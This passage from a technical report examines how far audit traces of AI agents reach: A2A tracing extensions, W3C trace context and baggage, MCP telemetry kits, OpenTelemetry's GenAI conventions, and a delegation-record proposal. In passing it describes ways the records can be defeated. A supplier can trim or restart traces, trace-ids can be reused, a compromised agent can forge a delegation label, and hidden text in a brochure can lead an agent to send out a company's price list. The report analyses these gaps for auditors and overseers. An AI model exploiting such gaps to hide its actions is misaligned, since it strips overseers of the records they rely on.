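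Another reply is that the principle of opaque execution doesn't require agents to share their internal workings, but a supplier can choose to share them. tRPC Group's framework does this by putting tool calls, code execution and reasoning steps in parts of the A2A message that the protocol leaves open for additions. This reading of the principle is correct, but it leaves the decision with the supplier, and a supplier whose agent has made a serious mistake has the least reason to volunteer the details.

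The supplier could also hide its tool calls from every customer and still show them to an auditor, such as a regulator, but A2A provides little support for this. Under the specification, agents SHOULD provide audit trails for sensitive operations, but the specification doesn't define a sensitive operation or the contents of a trail, or give anyone the right to read one.

There is a strong case for hiding tool inputs and reasoning, and a weaker one for hiding that another company took part. The supplier could reveal that it hired a freight company without revealing its profit margin. Naming the other company can still be sensitive, for instance if the supplier is a reseller and fears that the buyer will go straight to the manufacturer. But A2A has no standard option for disclosing only which companies were involved, so a buyer who wants just that list has to arrange it by contract or through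 an extension.

### The Traceability extension

*A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025), by Google engineers, presents a Traceability extension that fills part of this gap. It lets a remote agent return a structured log of what it did, called a `ResponseTrace`, which is meant to help developers evaluate how agents communicate and diagnose failures. The extension is a sample that developers can adopt and isn't part of the core protocol.

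Each step in a `ResponseTrace` records a single operation. A `ToolInvocation` step records a call to a tool, such as a function or another company's web service. An `AgentInvocation` step records a call to another agent, which may or may not use A2A. If that agent also supports the extension, it returns its own `ResponseTrace`, which the calling agent can place inside the `AgentInvocation` step. Each later agent can do the same, so a trace can in principle reach the end of the chain.

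*A2A Traceability Extension*, an independent guide by MILO, lists the fields of a step, including an identifier, the parent step's identifier, start and end times, the delay in milliseconds, the cost, the number of tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) and any error. For the pump order, the supplier might return the trace below. The layout is simplified, and the names inside each invocation are illustrative.

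```
{
  "trace_id": "trace-5520",
  "steps": [
    {
      "step_id": "s1",
      "ToolInvocation": {
        "tool": "price_lookup",
        "parameters": { "item": "pump-P40", "quantity": 40 }
      },
      "start_time": "2026-10-05T09:40:52.100Z",
      "end_time": "2026-10-05T09:40:52.740Z",
      "latency": 640
    },
    {
      "step_id": "s2",
      "AgentInvocation": {
        "agent": "FreightAgent",
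        "request": "Deliver 40 pumps to Leeds by 30 October",
        "ResponseTrace": {
          "trace_id": "trace-f19",
          "steps": [
            {
              "step_id": "f1",
              "ToolInvocation": {
                "tool": "reserve_lorry",
                "parameters": { "to": "leeds", "pallets": 4 }
              },
              "start_time": "2026-10-05T09:40:55.300Z",
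              "end_time": "2026-10-05T09:41:04.500Z",
              "latency": 9200
            }
          ]
        }
      },
      "start_time": "2026-10-05T09:40:53.000Z",
      "end_time": "2026-10-05T09:41:05.200Z",
      "latency": 12200
    }
  ]
}
```

From this trace the buyer can see that the supplier's agent asked its pricing tool for 40 pumps, not 400, which rules out a wrong quantity as the cause of a high price. The buyer can also see that a freight company took part and that reserving a lorry caused most of the delay. If the reservation had failed, the error could appear on that step, and the buyer's engineers would know which company to call.

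Stephens and colleagues describe the trace as logging only the requests that an agent makes, and MILO's listed fields include neither tool results nor the model's reasoning. The buyer can therefore see that the supplier looked up a price, but not what the tool returned or how much the supplier added to it. This is a reasonable compromise with opaque execution, since the buyer sees the sequence of work but not the figures that the supplier most wants to protect. Tool inputs can also be sensitive, and MILO advises developers to keep passwords out of the trace and to record a user's identifier instead.

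The supplier's developers also decide how much the trace covers. MILO describes several ways to add tracing, from writing each step by hand to wrapping the agent's client software so that every call through it produces a step automatically. A wrapper is less likely to miss a call, but it can't record one that the agent makes by another route. The buyer can't independently check which method the supplier used or whether the supplier removed a step before sending the trace.

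Stephens and colleagues say that nesting provides "a complete, end-to-end view of the entire workflow". This holds only if every agent in the chain supports the extension. If the freight company's agent doesn't, step `s2` remains but the trace inside it is missing, so the buyer knows that the supplier hired a freight company but not what that company did. If the freight company passed the delivery on to a subcontractor, the buyer wouldn't learn that the subcontractor exists.

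Nesting also raises a question of consent. The freight company returns its trace to its customer, the supplier, which then passes it to a buyer the freight company doesn't know. The freight company may have been willing to show the supplier how it books lorries, but no one else. To respect this, the supplier would have to remove those details before forwarding the trace, which would again leave the buyer with an incomplete record.

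The buyer can't force the supplier to provide a trace. An A2A agent lists the extensions it supports in its Agent Card, and a client requests one by naming it in a header. The specification lets the remote agent mark an extension as required, in which case it must reject clients that don't support it, but a client can't impose the same requirement on the remote agent. If the client requests an unsupported version of an extension that the remote agent hasn't marked as required, the remote agent SHOULD continue without it. A purchasing agent that insists on traces therefore has to read the card first and choose another supplier if the extension is missing.

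Small incompatibilities can have the same effect. In MILO's guide, the header that activates tracing is `X-A2A-Extensions`, but in version 1.0 of A2A the header is `A2A-Extensions`. An agent that recognises only the newer name could send a normal quote with no trace.

Other developers have also built ways for A2A agents to disclose their work. Arklex's documentation for its arksim software describes an A2A extension through which an agent reports its tool calls. Arksim can also capture tool calls automatically from agents connected directly in Python code, but the documentation marks automatic capture as "not applicable" to A2A agents. Opaque execution therefore means in practice that arksim can record only what the remote agent is set up to report. A buyer whose suppliers use arksim's extension, tRPC Group's additions and Google's sample would have to handle three different formats.

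### Passing on an identifier and getting nothing back

Aion publishes an A2A extension that is also called Traceability but sends trace data in the opposite direction, from the client to the remote agent. The client attaches trace context to its request, mainly an identifier in a header called `traceparent`, and the remote agent passes it on to any agents and tools it calls. The remote agent returns none of this in its reply. Aion says servers should match up their records "directly in shared logging/tracing backends", meaning a monitoring system that all the parties use.

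This works well if one company runs all the agents. Each agent sends its own records to the company's monitoring system under the same identifier, and an engineer can view the entire job there. The records don't have to pass through the other agents, so an agent in the middle can't trim them and the replies stay small.

The pump order involves three companies, which probably don't share a monitoring system. The purchasing agent sends its identifier and the supplier records the call to the pricing tool under it, but the buyer sees no more than it would have without the extension. The identifier could still help in a dispute, because the buyer could ask the supplier for all records filed under it, but the supplier would have to find them and agree to hand them over.

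Even the identifier may be lost when work passes between companies. Aion allows an agent to ignore, clean up or replace trace context from an untrusted outsider, which is sensible because anyone can put false or malicious data in a header. If the supplier replaces the buyer's identifier without recording the old one alongside the new one, the two companies no longer share an identifier for the work.

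Unlike Google's sample, which shows the buyer the supplier's steps, Aion's extension may reveal information about the buyer to the supplier and the freight company. It can carry "baggage" alongside the identifier, a set of labels such as the customer's name or the channel through which a request arrived. Agents should normally pass these labels on to everyone further along, and a receiver may log them. Aion therefore warns against putting passwords or personal data in them, but a label such as `project=factory-closure` could be just as damaging if it reached the freight company.

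A supplier could support both extensions, which would give the buyer a summary of the supplier's steps and an identifier for requesting the full records.

A2A's own guidance is closer to Aion's approach. Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* (2025) says that clients and servers SHOULD take part in distributed tracing, for example through OpenTelemetry, and SHOULD pass trace context in standard web headers. It also recommends that both sides keep detailed logs that include the task's identifier and the trace context. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* repeats this advice and adds that servers should publish metrics such as request and error rates. Both still recommend logging a `sessionId`, although A2A version 1.0 groups related tasks by `contextId`.

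A deployer that follows this advice will have a usable record of its own half of each exchange. The advice does much less for an overseer who needs the other half, because it doesn't ask the supplier to share its logs with the buyer. The core specification also doesn't require the tracing that the guidance recommends. It defines two standard headers, for the protocol version and extensions, and neither carries trace context.

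### Other agent-to-agent protocols

Two other protocols have addressed the same problem as A2A. The Agent Network Protocol, an open-source project, differs mainly in how agents prove who they are. It uses decentralised identifiers, which an agent can prove it controls with a cryptographic key, so two agents can recognise each other without first opening accounts at each other's companies. These identifiers give an overseer better evidence of which agent sent a message. Agents can also negotiate the format of their exchange, but the protocol doesn't require a remote agent to reveal its tool calls or subcontractors. IBM launched the other protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol, in March 2025. Its team joined the A2A project under the Linux Foundation in August 2025 and began winding down development of its own protocol.

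## What do telemetry standards record, and what do they leave out?

MCP's maintainers have deprecated its Logging feature and point developers to OpenTelemetry, which A2A's guidance also recommends. OpenTelemetry records work as spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a tool call, and holds the operation's name, its start and end times, and labels called attributes. The spans from one request form a tree called a trace. How much an overseer can learn from a trace depends on the identifiers that link spans from different programs and on which attributes each program records.

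### One identifier through the pump order

The identifiers follow W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. Software normally sends them in an HTTP header named `traceparent`. When the purchasing agent calls the stock tool, the value could be:

```
00-7c1e5a90b2d84f63a1f0c9e47d25b386-22bb7e01c49d5a36-01
```

The `00` is the version of the format. The next 32 characters are the trace-id, which stays the same for the whole job. W3C recommends generating it at random, so two unconnected companies are very unlikely to pick the same one. The next 16 characters are the parent-id, which identifies the sender's current span. The receiver records it as the parent of its own span, and replaces it with its own span's identifier when it makes further requests. The last two characters hold flags.

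The table below follows the order, assuming all three companies record spans and pass the identifiers on. It gives only the first four characters of each span's identifier.

| Span | Recorded by | Identifier | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle the manager's order | Purchasing agent | 11aa | None |
| Call `check_stock` | Purchasing agent | 22bb | 11aa |
| Run `check_stock` | Stock server | 33cc | 22bb |
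| Ask the supplier for a quote | Purchasing agent | 44dd | 11aa |
| Prepare the quote | Supplier's agent | 55ee | 44dd |
| Call the pricing tool | Supplier's agent | 66ff | 55ee |
| Run the pricing tool | Pricing server | 77a0 | 66ff |
| Ask the freight company to deliver | Supplier's agent | 88b1 | 55ee |
| Arrange the delivery | Freight company's agent | 99c2 | 88b1 |

Suppose the supplier's agent leaves out the `traceparent` header when it hires the freight company. Under the standard, the freight company's software then creates a new trace-id, and span 99c2 becomes the start of an unrelated trace. The supplier still holds span 88b1, which shows that it contacted the freight company, but a search of the freight company's records for the original trace-id finds nothing.

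The trace can be more misleading if the supplier's agent records no spans and forwards the header unchanged, which W3C permits. The freight company then receives 44dd as the parent-id, so its span appears immediately under the purchasing agent's request. An auditor with the spans from the buyer and the freight company would see a complete tree in which the buyer seems to have hired the freight company directly.

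The supplier may also start a new trace on purpose. W3C allows this where a company fears that outsiders could use the identifier to link its requests, though it considers that risk theoretical and asks software makers to keep restarts to a minimum. An outsider can also make the receiver's monitoring data unusable by reusing existing trace-ids.

Even if nobody breaks the trace, each company's spans normally stay in its own monitoring system. If the buyer obtains the freight company's spans but not the supplier's, span 99c2 lists a parent that the buyer doesn't have, so the buyer can at least tell that a span is missing. The buyer can't detect a missing span this way if it has no children. If the supplier hands over its records without spans 66ff and 77a0, nothing in the rest of the tree refers to the pricing tool.

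### Sampling, tracestate and baggage

The current version of the standard defines only one flag, called sampled. In the example, `01` means that the sender may have recorded its span, and `00` would mean that it hadn't. Systems with heavy traffic often keep only a sample of their traces to save money, and the flag lets later programs keep the same ones. W3C treats the flag as a recommendation, because the sender might be faulty or malicious, or the receiver might have too much traffic to record everything.

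The flag makes it much more likely that a whole trace is kept. If three companies each kept one trace in 100, choosing independently at random, the chance that all three kept any given trace would be one in a million. If the supplier and the freight company follow the buyer's flag, that chance is one in 100. This is adequate for finding slow software, but an auditor who asks about a particular order will usually find that nobody kept its trace.

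Some systems wait until a job has finished and then keep the traces that were slow or ended in an error. This is more useful to engineers than a random sample, but it doesn't help much with an agent's mistakes. An order for 400 pumps instead of 40 can go through quickly and without an error, so the system may discard its trace. A deployer that wants to use traces as evidence should exempt consequential operations from sampling.

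A second header, `tracestate`, lets different monitoring products add their own identifiers, with the most recent one first. It isn't a reliable list of everyone who handled the request. It can hold at most 32 entries, and each monitoring system has only one, so a system that handles the request twice overwrites its earlier entry. Companies that record nothing don't appear.

Neither `traceparent` nor `tracestate` may contain personal information. Baggage, the set of labels that Aion's extension can also carry, has its own header and is covered by a separate W3C standard, *Propagation format for distributed context* (2024). That standard is still a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which W3C gathers experience from implementers. One of its examples is a label that identifies a user, `userId=alice`. Software that follows the standard must pass on all the labels if there are no more than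 64 and they fit within 8,192 bytes. Otherwise, it may drop any of them.

A label such as `order=PO-118` would let each company in the pump order find its own records of the job by order number, even where the trace-id had changed. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on Kubernetes, proposes using baggage to carry the identifier of the user who delegated authority. Any program on the route can change such a label, so it is poor evidence that the user approved anything. W3C, like Aion, warns about disclosure. If the header holds anything confidential, W3C advises application owners to remove it from requests that leave the organisation.

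### Why MCP puts the identifiers in the message

MCP can carry the same three values in the `_meta` block of a message. Without the keys that MCP requires, the block for the stock check could look like this:

```
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-7c1e5a90b2d84f63a1f0c9e47d25b386-22bb7e01c49d5a36-01",
  "baggage": "order=PO-118"
}
```

HTTP headers alone would not be enough to carry the identifiers, because stdio, the connection to tools on the host's own machine, has no headers. OpenObserve, a monitoring company, points out that putting the identifiers in `_meta` works over both stdio and HTTP. However, a gateway that reads only headers misses them, so it can log that an agent called `check_stock` but can't connect that log entry to the rest of the trace. A related proposal, SEP-2028, deals with copying values from `_meta` into HTTP headers.

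Developers were already using `_meta` in this way before MCP's specification mentioned it. Adrian Cole opened a proposal to document the practice, SEP-414, in April 2025, according to Model Context Protocol. The proposal mainly addresses naming. MCP generally expects keys in `_meta` to begin with a reversed domain name, such as `io.modelcontextprotocol`, so that two developers don't use the same key for different things. If one kit had sent `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` while another looked for `traceparent`, the receiver would have ignored the value and the trace would have broken. SEP-414 exempts the three tracing keys from this rule and specifies W3C's formats for their values.

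SEP-414 does not require clients or servers to send trace context keys. The Model Context Protocol's rules on names and formats apply "when" software passes trace context in `_meta`. A client that never sends a `traceparent` still conforms to MCP, as does a server that ignores one it receives. The changelog for the July 2026 revision lists the addition as a minor change that documents a convention.

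This is still an improvement, because two companies that both want to join their traces no longer have to agree on a format first. Whether a trace exists at all depends on the software each company uses.

### What the development kits do

Most developers build MCP clients and servers with a kit that handles the protocol, so the kit's defaults largely determine what those clients and servers record. The Python kit records the most by default. According to Model Context Protocol's *OpenTelemetry*, every server built with the Python kit creates a span for each message it receives. For the stock check, the span's name would be `tools/call check_stock`, and its attributes would include the method, the protocol version, the request's id and the tool's name.

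The span also shows an error if the result has `isError` set to true. A gateway that reads only headers would miss this error. The attributes listed in the kit's documentation don't include the tool's arguments or its result, so an engineer could see that a stock check had failed but not which item the agent asked about.

By default, these spans are not recorded. The kit includes only the part of OpenTelemetry that lets a program create spans. Creating one does nothing until someone installs the rest and configures an exporter, which sends spans to a monitoring system. The documentation says that until then the spans add almost no overhead and "nobody is collecting them". But it also says that every server is "already traced", which could easily lead a deployer to assume that a record exists.

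Kludex (2026), who proposed this tracing for the Python kit, also included client-side spans. If client and server both run the kit, the client adds the trace context to the request and the server reads it, with no extra code. This is fairly new. Version 2 of the kit passes the context natively, but version 1 can need a workaround. In Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, the module *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation* has to modify version 1's private internals to join some traces.

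The Ruby kit leaves nearly all of the tracing work to developers. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* says the kit passes `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` to the tool unchanged but doesn't depend on OpenTelemetry. The tool's author has to hand the values to a tracing library, and the client's author has to supply them with each request. *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414*, the note on the code change that added this feature, says the TypeScript kit takes the same approach.

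Suppose the purchasing agent uses the Python kit and the stock server uses the Ruby one. If an exporter is in place, the agent's side records span 22bb. The server receives the trace context but doesn't record span 33cc unless its author has written the extra code. Without that code, the trace stops at the server even though both programs support SEP-414.

The Ruby kit has no telemetry library, so it has less code to maintain and the developer can choose any tracing system. The C# kit is closer to Python's, since its developers changed its span names and attributes in January 2026 to match OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP (*Align telemetry with OpenTelemetry MCP semantic conventions*, 2026). Python's default seems better for an overseer, because a deployer's operations team can turn on collection through installation and configuration, while a server written in Ruby may need new code from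 its author.

### OpenTelemetry's vocabulary for agents

OpenTelemetry also publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for kinds of span and their attributes. If one program records the model's name as `model` and another records it as `llm_name`, an overseer has to match the two fields before comparing the records. Under the generative AI conventions, both programs should use `gen_ai.request.model`.

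The conventions have a span for each main step of an agent's work. A `chat` span records a call to a model and an `execute_tool` span records the running of a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds `create_agent` and `invoke_agent`, for setting up an agent and giving it work. MCP has its own client and server spans, whose names begin with the method. Part of the purchasing agent's trace could then look like this:

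```
invoke_agent PurchasingAgent
├── chat (the model selects the stock tool)
├── tools/call check_stock (client)
│   └── tools/call check_stock (server)
└── chat (the model reads the result)
```

An `execute_tool` span and an MCP client span could describe the same tool call, so an auditor who counted spans could count that call twice. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* explains that MCP tracing software should add its attributes to an existing tool span rather than create a second one.

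The tree of spans shows which steps the agent took and in what order, but not why the model chose this supplier. Any text that might help explain the choice is in the messages, which the software doesn't record by default. Greptime, which sells a telemetry database, says that agent spans open up the black box of an agent's reasoning, but that seems too strong.

In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* listed technology-specific conventions for MCP and several model providers but not for A2A. A developer can still record a request to the supplier as an `invoke_agent` span with the agent's name and version. A2A's `contextId` might fit the attribute for a conversation's identifier, but no attribute obviously fits the task's identifier. The buyer's engineers would need to add their own to find `task-5520` in their traces.

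Each attribute has a requirement level. Software that follows the conventions must record Required attributes, and must record Conditionally Required ones when the stated condition holds, such as the operation ending in an error. It should record Recommended attributes unless there is a good reason not to, and Opt-In attributes only if the user asks for them. The table covers the attributes that matter most for the pump order, mainly from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

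| Information | Attribute | Level | In a default record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of operation | `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required | Yes |
| Model provider | `gen_ai.provider.name` | Required for calls to models and agents | Yes |
| Model requested | `gen_ai.request.model` | Conditionally Required | If available |
| Model that replied | `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended | Usually |
| Amount of text processed | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Recommended | Usually |
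| Conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Conditionally Required | If available |
| Agent's name and version | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Conditionally Required | If available |
| Tool's name | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended | Usually |
| Type of error | `error.type` | Conditionally Required | After an error |
| Messages sent to the model | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Opt-In | No |
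| Model's replies | `gen_ai.output.messages` | Opt-In | No |
| System instructions | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Opt-In | No |
| Tools offered to the model | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Opt-In | No |
| Tool arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Opt-In | No |
| Tool result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-In | No |

System instructions are the standing rules a developer gives a model, such as "never order more than 100 units without approval". They are among the first things an investigator would want after a bad order. The record of an MCP call does not show whether the agent could have chosen a read-only tool. The list of tools offered to the model would show this, but OpenTelemetry advises against recording that list by default because it can be large.

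Some default attributes are also less reliable than they look. The recorded provider name is based on the information available to the tracing software, and it may not be the company that ran the model, because some platforms pass requests on to others. A deployer that has approved only one provider should compare the recorded name with the server's address and the name of the model that replied.

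The conventions are still at the Development stage, so their names may change, and some already have. According to Greptime's history, version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and reorganised how software records messages, and version 1.39 introduced the conventions for MCP. To avoid breaking existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry says software built for version 1.36 or earlier should keep the old names unless the user opts in to the new ones. Two companies can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry and use different names for the same fact. This creates more translation work for a regulator comparing them, though tools can do much of it automatically.

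*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. The MCP attributes needed some updating when they moved. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* page, which now marks them as moved, includes `mcp.session.id` and the method `logging/setLevel`. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions and that method, although the Logging feature itself is only deprecated.

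### Why the contents are off by default

OpenTelemetry says that software SHOULD NOT capture instructions, inputs and outputs by default but SHOULD let users turn capture on. It gives the sensitivity and size of the text as reasons, and also mentions storage costs, regulation and the need for different access rules for operational and user data.

Personal data is the clearest of these concerns. The pump order contains little of it, but an agent that screens job applicants puts names, addresses and employment histories into its prompts. Engineers who investigate slow requests can normally read every span, though they don't need to see applicants' files. If the deployer sends its telemetry to an outside monitoring company, that company also receives a copy. Data protection law may restrict such copies, and a tracing library's developers can't know which rules apply to each user.

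A secret can be copied many times in an agent's records because the software around a model usually resends the whole conversation with each model call. Suppose an agent makes 20 model calls, and a tool returns a password between the third and the fourth. With full content capture, the password is recorded in the tool's span and again in the inputs of the next 17 model calls. Deleting it from the tool's span leaves the other 17 copies in place.

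The same repetition increases the volume of recorded data. If each turn adds *k* tokens to the conversation, the recorded inputs of *n* calls total *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. At 1,000 tokens a turn, 20 calls produce 210,000 tokens of recorded input from a 20,000-token conversation. In a small example from Greptime, an agent's first model call has 1,523 input tokens and its second has 2,841. The model provider had already stored 1,523 of the second call's tokens, so a full record keeps that text twice.

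The cost of recording depends heavily on traffic and on how long the company keeps the data. W3C warns that recording every request becomes "prohibitively expensive, at load", but it gives no figure, and its standard predates today's agents. Metadata for a purchasing agent that handles a few hundred orders a day should be cheap to keep, but keeping the full contents of a customer service agent's millions of conversations would cost much more.

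A store of full contents is also an attractive target for theft. An attacker who wanted the manufacturing company's stock levels, supplier negotiations and its staff's instructions would normally have to break into several systems. The agent's telemetry could hold extracts from all of them in one system, and its designers may have expected it to store only timings and error codes.

These are good reasons for a default, since the same libraries run in hobby projects and in hospitals. But the default limits what an overseer can check later, because nobody can turn on capture for a job that has already finished. If the supplier delivers 400 pumps and the manager insists that the order was for 40, the default trace shows when the agent contacted the supplier and that the request succeeded, but not the quantity ordered.

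### Redaction, separate storage and metadata alone

One option is to record message contents but remove sensitive parts such as passwords. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow tracing software to offer filters and to let deployers run their own code on messages before recording them. If this code runs inside the agent's program, the original text never enters the telemetry, whereas a separate collector can remove a password only after it has left the program.

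Redaction works best on text with a fixed form, such as card numbers or access keys, and is much less dependable for ordinary language. The manufacturing company would want to hide "Start at £400 a pump, but accept £460" from its supplier, but the sentence contains nothing that a simple pattern for secrets would match. A stricter filter could remove all numbers, but it would also remove the order quantity in dispute. Replacing each name with a consistent code is often a better compromise, because an auditor can still tell that two messages concern the same person.

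Another option is to store the contents separately and put only a reference to them on the span. The company can then let engineers read the traces while restricting the contents to a few investigators, and delete the two on different schedules. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with sensitive data or a large volume of telemetry. Greptime says most teams end up doing this in production, though it gives no figures and has a commercial interest in storage.

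Separate storage also helps with sampling. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the code that uploads the contents should run whether or not the system keeps the trace. A deployer could keep one trace in 100 for its engineers and the contents of every order for its auditors. The uploading code would need to save the trace-id with the contents, because most orders would have no span left to hold the reference. However, support for uploading is optional, and OpenTelemetry hasn't yet settled on a common way to record the references, so an auditor who examines several companies may have to learn a different arrangement at each one. The contents can also still be stolen, although fewer people have access to them.

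Recording only metadata is the cheapest option and the safest for privacy. It shows that the agent checked the stock before it asked for a quote, how long each step took and which model it used, but not whether the agent did the right thing with what it learned. Metadata can also reveal sensitive information. OpenTelemetry's example addresses for MCP resources include the path of a report in a user's documents folder, and a path like that can contain a client's name or the subject of a legal case.

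The manufacturing company would probably do best to keep metadata for every call and store full contents separately for the few operations that commit money or delete data. It could also add the item and quantity to the order's span as custom attributes, which take up very little space and would settle the dispute over 40 or 400 pumps without anyone reading the negotiation.

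## Can an overseer reconstruct who delegated what to whom?

An auditor who can read every span from the pump order can see that the purchasing agent's request to the supplier triggered the freight booking, but not whose permission covered the booking. The manager authorised a purchase of 40 pumps, but the supplier chose to hire a freight company and agreed to pay it.

### Causation and authority

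A trace records which request set off which. This is different from authority, which is about whose permission an action relied on. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) defines a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent, independent of any single trace. If the manager tells the agent to keep at least 40 pumps in stock, the agent might check the stock every Monday for a year. Each check starts a new trace, but all 52 rely on the same instruction.

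Conversely, one trace can cover actions that rely on two people's permission. Suppose a maintenance engineer asks the same agent for spare seals while it is working on the manager's order, and the agent puts both items in one message to the supplier. That message and everything it sets off belong to one trace. If the engineer had no right to spend the company's money, an auditor would need to separate the two requests, but both have the same trace identifier.

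### Two delegations in one log

Mishra and Sharad argue that ordinary logs and traces can't, in general, establish who delegated what to whom. They describe the records as a set of events, the causal links between them, and attributes such as the actor, tool, action and time. The auditor wants a further relation that assigns each event to the delegation it relied on.

The example has six events, split between two traces, A and B. One agent works under two delegations at once, d1 and d2, and uses Google Drive, Slack (a messaging service) and Confluence (a company wiki).

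| Event | Action | Trace | Divided by trace | Divided by tool | Divided by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a Drive file | A | d1 | d1 | d1 |
| 2 | Read Slack | B | d2 | d2 | d1 |
| 3 | Read a Drive file | A | d1 | d1 | d1 |
| 4 | Read Confluence | B | d2 | d2 | d2 |
| 5 | Post to Slack | B | d2 | d2 | d2 |
| 6 | Write a Drive file | A | d1 | d1 | d2 |

Mishra and Sharad present the division by trace and the division by tool as two incompatible readings of the same log. The example doesn't work as printed, because the three events in trace A are also the three Drive events, so both divisions give the same answer. The division by time, added here in the last column, repairs the example. It fits the log equally well but puts the write to Drive under the other delegation, so an auditor asking who authorised that write would get a different answer from it than from the other two.

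The general proposition doesn't depend on the example. It holds that if the recorded attributes don't encode the delegation, at least two different assignments of events to delegations would produce exactly the same records. The proof takes any log with at least two events and two delegations. Pick some of the events, though not all, and assign them to d1 and the rest to d2. Then pick a different group for d1 and do the same. In Mishra and Sharad's notation, the records are the output of a function that discards the assignment:

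```
F(E, R_causal, attr, D, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr)
```

*E* is the set of events, *R_causal* the causal links between them, *attr* their attributes, *D* the set of delegations and *R_auth* the assignment of events to delegations. The records are the same whatever *R_auth* is, so nobody can work out the true assignment from them. With six events and two delegations, each covering at least one event, there are 62 possible assignments.

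The conclusion follows almost by definition from the assumption that no attribute encodes the delegation, since nobody can read from a record a fact that the record omits. The proposition is still a useful warning to anyone who hopes to recover the missing fact by collecting more traces or analysing them more cleverly.

The assumption fits the pump order fairly well. None of MCP's reserved fields identifies the manager's instruction, and Mishra and Sharad note that OpenTelemetry can carry a delegation identifier but doesn't define one. Other fields can still narrow the possibilities. If the log names the user behind each call, the auditor can separate the manager's requests from the engineer's, though two instructions from the manager on the same morning would still look alike. Timing and permissions also limit the possibilities, because an action can't rely on a later instruction and a read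 permission can't cover a write. The proof leaves out these limits and treats every assignment as possible. It therefore rules out certainty in general, but an auditor's best guess may still be right most of the time.

Mishra and Sharad reject the obvious alternative of labeling each event with a session or task identifier, because retries can create several sessions for one delegation and agents in different programs start their own sessions. A flat label also can't show that one agent's job came from another's. These are good objections for a large system, but a company with a single agent that opens one conversation for each job could probably manage with the conversation's identifier.

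### Recording the delegation when the agent acts

Mishra and Sharad's remedy is to record the delegation at the time of the action. They propose a record format called the Common Information Model (CIM), and a gateway between the agent and its tools that writes the records. When the manager gives an instruction, the gateway checks who the manager is, creates a delegation identifier and ties the two together. It then attaches the identifier to every tool call under that instruction. For the stock check, a record could look like this:

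```
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:40:31Z",
  "event_id": "e-204",
  "delegation_id": "del-7b3a",
  "delegation_parent_id": null,
  "principal": { "user_id": "manager-17" },
  "agent": { "agent_id": "PurchasingAgent" },
  "tool": { "name": "stock", "operation": "check_stock" },
  "action": { "semantic": "read", "outcome": "success" },
  "trace": { "trace_id": "7c1e5a90b2d84f63a1f0c9e47d25b386" }
}
```

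The trace identifier is optional, so the record still shows the authority behind a call when the trace breaks. The parent field links a delegation to the one it came from. If the purchasing agent starts a second agent to compare suppliers, the gateway can give that agent its own identifier and enter `del-7b3a` as its parent. An auditor can then find everything either agent did for the manager by searching for `del-7b3a` and its descendants.

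The `semantic` field maps each tool's operations to a few common verbs, with read, write, share and invoke as the minimum. Without it, an auditor looking for every case where an agent sent data outside the company would need a separate search for each tool. The gateway assigns the verb based on the operation's name and type, without inspecting the contents. This protects privacy, but the verb can be misleading. If a tool called `get_quote` also reserved the goods, its calls would probably appear as reads.

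The gateway must also mark missing information explicitly. If a stock check arrives with no delegation attached, perhaps because a nightly schedule triggered it, the gateway records the delegation as unbound or unknown. A blank field would leave the auditor unsure whether nobody had delegated the task or the software had lost the identifier.

A developer could instead put a `delegation_id` in baggage, the labels that travel with trace context. If every program faithfully copied and recorded the label, the proposition would no longer apply, because an attribute would encode the delegation. Mishra and Sharad object that an auditor needs more than the label. It doesn't show which delegation came from which, and there is no rule about who may create a label or how it relates to an authenticated person. A compromised agent could therefore copy the identifier of someone else's harmless job. Two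 tools could share the label and still describe the same action in different words, and an auditor couldn't tell what a missing label meant.

Of these, the lack of any link to an authenticated person seems the most serious. A company that runs all its own agents can agree on verbs and parent links informally, but the identifier would still be as easy to change as any other baggage label. In CIM, the gateway treats the identity it has checked as authoritative and anything the agent supplies as an untrusted hint.

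Even a complete delegation record doesn't show that the person wanted the action. Suppose hidden text in a supplier's brochure makes the purchasing agent send out the company's price list. The gateway would record this under the manager's delegation, because the agent was using the manager's authority. Mishra and Sharad accept this limit and suggest looking for sudden changes in what an agent accesses. In their example, someone asks an agent to summarise fourth-quarter sales, and it then reads a table of employees' pay and posts details from it in a busy Slack channel. If every step carried the same identifier, a reviewer could see that the agent had gone well beyond the request, but not whether the cause was an attack, a mistake or a vague instruction.

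Someone could also evade searches by splitting a job into many delegations. An employee might use ten delegations to have agents read one confidential document each, and an eleventh to have an agent share them all. Since each record names the person as well as the delegation, the auditor can find all eleven by searching for that person.

### How the alternatives performed

Mishra and Sharad tested how well an auditor could reconstruct delegation without delegation identifiers. Most of their data are synthetic, produced by a generator that simulated 10,000 users, 100,000 agents and a million files. Between 60 and 80 per cent of events carried a trace identifier. The agents followed three patterns of work, each run 3,000 times: parallel tasks across several tools, teams of cooperating agents, and repeated attempts after failures.

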